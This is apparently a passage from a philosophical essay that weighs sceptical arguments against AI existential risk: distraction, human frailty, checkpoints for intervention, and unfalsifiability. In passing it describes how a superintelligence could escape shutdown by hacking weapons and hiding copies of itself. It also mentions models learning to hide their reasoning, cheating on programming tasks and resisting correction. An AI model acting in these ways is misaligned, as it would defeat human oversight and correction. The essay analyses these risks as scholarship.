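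They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from a model's training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. Their conclusion about the causal claims is reasonable, but one governor's decisions are weak evidence about politicians in general.

The evidence about the public is better. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in two of the experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

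The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, ratings of how much those harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such fall in the third and largest experiment. Participants also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

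These results count against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. But the participants saw a few headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. The experiments also measured opinions, and it is easier for a person to worry about two risks at once than for a parliamentary committee to find time for hearings on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, therefore treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions.

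The best version of the argument is therefore about institutions. Regulators have few AI specialists, and a specialist who spends the year on tests for rogue AI can't spend it investigating a biased hiring system. A sceptic could support this argument by showing that agencies or funders cut their work on present harms when they took up existential risk. Evidence that both kinds of work grew together would count against it. The two kinds of work can also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of present AI could make other existential risks worse. If so, reducing those harms would help with both problems.

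Even the institutional version needs a further premise to show that attention should go elsewhere, namely that the present harms deserve it more. Whether they do depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell supplies something like this premise when she calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity very unlikely and speculative. Her argument then depends on that judgement, which the evidence about distraction doesn't support.

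### The Argument from Human Frailty

Some critics expect people to be the source of the danger. AI might cause a disaster because someone gives it a careless instruction, trusts it too much or uses it as a weapon. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, for example, blames many of the risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Swoboda and colleagues turn this idea into an argument, which in shortened form runs:

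1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. So people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They already have other reasons to do that.
4. If so, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios about superintelligence or AI takeover.
5. Therefore, there is little need to do so.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth line. Swoboda and colleagues object that people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which frailties matter. They also doubt that people can overcome their frailties well enough, especially with only one chance to control a superintelligence. They conclude that the argument contains an important truth about ordinary human limitations but does not justify neglecting the more extreme scenarios.

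Another problem is that the argument looks persuasive only if "frailty" changes meaning partway through. If the word means ordinary faults such as carelessness and malice, the first line is doubtful, because careful and well-meaning developers could still build a misaligned system if nobody knew how to align one. If it also covers gaps in human knowledge, the first line is much easier to accept. But then our ignorance of how to align powerful AI is one of the frailties to reduce, and reducing it may require the research that, according to the conclusion, is unnecessary.

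Reducing a frailty may not reduce the risk by much either. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake. The chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. If better training and rules halve each developer's chance, the combined chance is still about 39 per cent.

A sceptic can drop the claim that human frailty is always necessary and argue about priorities instead. Secure computers, legal liability and prompt reporting of accidents would help against many kinds of AI disaster, including ones nobody has imagined, while research on AI takeover may address a problem that never arises. On this view, the next million dollars should go to security, liability and reporting.

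This version is much harder to dismiss, and it might be right about some budgets. But it is about where to spend the next million, so it doesn't show that takeover research should get nothing. Some precautions also make little sense without the more unusual scenarios. For instance, some developers avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning so that it doesn't learn to hide what it is doing, a problem ordinary software doesn't have.

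### The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker answers the threat of an all-powerful, malevolent computer with "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argue in the magazine Noema that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, as people depend on plants for oxygen, until someone automated the whole economy. Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI was trying to exterminate them and would turn off the computers. By 2023, he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of misuse.

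Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks into one argument:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include people's decisions to build it, to give up control of the resources it needs, to automate the economy and to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, as well as their chance to shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
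4. Therefore, people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

The argument depends mostly on its third line. Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence are unpromising, because it could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and keep copies of itself in many places. They consider the decision whether to build it a more promising checkpoint, but that one works only if people recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. They point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

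That refusal is weak evidence about what companies would do after a serious accident. The replies about hacking and hidden copies apply only once there is a system far more capable than people.

A more basic weakness is that the conclusion is only about what people can do. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want everyone to stop before building a superintelligence, could accept that conclusion. To conclude that the risk is low, a sceptic has to add that people probably will intervene. Bostrom's argument for the risk has a similar gap, between what an AI could do and what it is likely to do.

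As Soares pointed out about Carlsmith's negated premises, a long list of ways to survive can make survival look too certain, because only one of them has to work. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that nobody recognises the danger, and that none of the ways to survive works in that case. The risk is then at least 20 per cent, however long the list is.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) offer a stronger version in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They deny that there will be a sharp line between AI that people can easily correct and AI that can kill everyone. They expect AI systems to spend time in a position like Microsoft's, too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but unable to take over the world. During that period, people could observe problems and fix them. They note that language models became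 much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept releasing models and correcting their faults, without any grand solution to alignment.

This is a good reason to doubt that everything depends on a single try. It would justify a low estimate of the risk if problems became visible in the intermediate period, developers fixed the causes, and the fixes still worked in more capable systems. The improvement since GPT-1 supports all three conditions to some extent, but only for systems that could not resist correction. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, however, there may never be an obvious moment to stop.

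### Is the risk claim unfalsifiable?

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, calls the position of people who fear AI non-scientific and asks, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" Koçak and colleagues reconstruct a fuller version from his podcast interview. In shortened form, it runs:

1. Arguments for AI existential risk make no testable predictions.
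2. Claims without testable predictions are speculation, not science.
3. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof.
4. The arguments also contradict themselves, because they describe an AI that is clever enough to destroy the world but foolish enough to follow a rule blindly.
5. Therefore, the risk is unfounded speculation and not a legitimate scientific concern.

The orthogonality thesis answers the alleged contradiction, since an AI could be brilliant at pursuing a foolish objective.

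The first line could mean two things. If it means that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, it is true, but nobody can safely test whether a full-scale nuclear war would kill billions of people either. Governments still have good reason to prevent such a war, and scientists can study parts of the claim, such as the effects of smoke on harvests. If the first line means that no part of the case for AI existential risk is testable, it is false, because people can test whether AI agents are becoming more capable or whether training removes power-seeking.

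Barnett and colleagues make the charge more carefully. They agree that demanding evidence from an actual hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable, but they object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems either, and that its defenders reinterpret whatever happens so that it fits. Yudkowsky and Soares do list examples of AI misbehaviour as evidence of "alien drives", including cheating on programming tasks and antisemitic remarks by the chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans also cheat and make antisemitic remarks, so the examples fit "human drives" better. This exchange is hard to settle because nobody had agreed beforehand what an alien drive would look like.

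But they also write that the theory most naturally predicts that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. If so, the theory does make a prediction, and the evidence counts against it. The charge of unfalsifiability then applies only to defenders who won't let any such evidence lower their confidence.

Even if the charge of unfalsifiability were correct, it would not show that the risk is low. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe, and every observation is equally likely whether or not catastrophe is coming. Their estimate should stay at 10 per cent, because the observations give them no reason to raise it to 95 per cent or lower it to 0.1 per cent.

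*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the larger a possible disaster is, the more certain people must be before they set it aside. This is compatible with demanding extraordinary proof, because that demand is about what to believe, while the paper's principle is about when to take precautions. A householder needs strong evidence to believe that the house will burn down this year, but only a small chance of fire to justify buying a smoke alarm. Still, anyone can invent a story in which everyone dies, so a story needs some support before it deserves attention, and some precautions are too burdensome for a small chance of disaster to justify.

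A sceptic can conclude from unfalsifiability, at most, that great confidence in doom is unjustified. To conclude that the risk is low, the sceptic also needs a reason to start with a low probability, and Andreessen suggests two.

One argument against AI existential risk is that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. This changes the meaning of "goal". A chess program isn't alive and may want nothing, but it still chooses moves that help it win. Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, which they can do without life or feelings.

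The other reason is that new technologies from electric lighting to the internet have set off panics, and the world survived them. This is the better argument, because it gives a reason to distrust alarm about new technology in general. But Andreessen accepts that some feared technologies did cause harm and that a panic can begin with a legitimate concern. The historical record would also look reassuring about extinction whatever the risk, because nobody would have survived to record a correct alarm. A sceptic who relies on this record still has to explain why AI resembles electric lighting in the relevant respects, which means arguing about what AI systems will be able to do and whether people will be able to control them.
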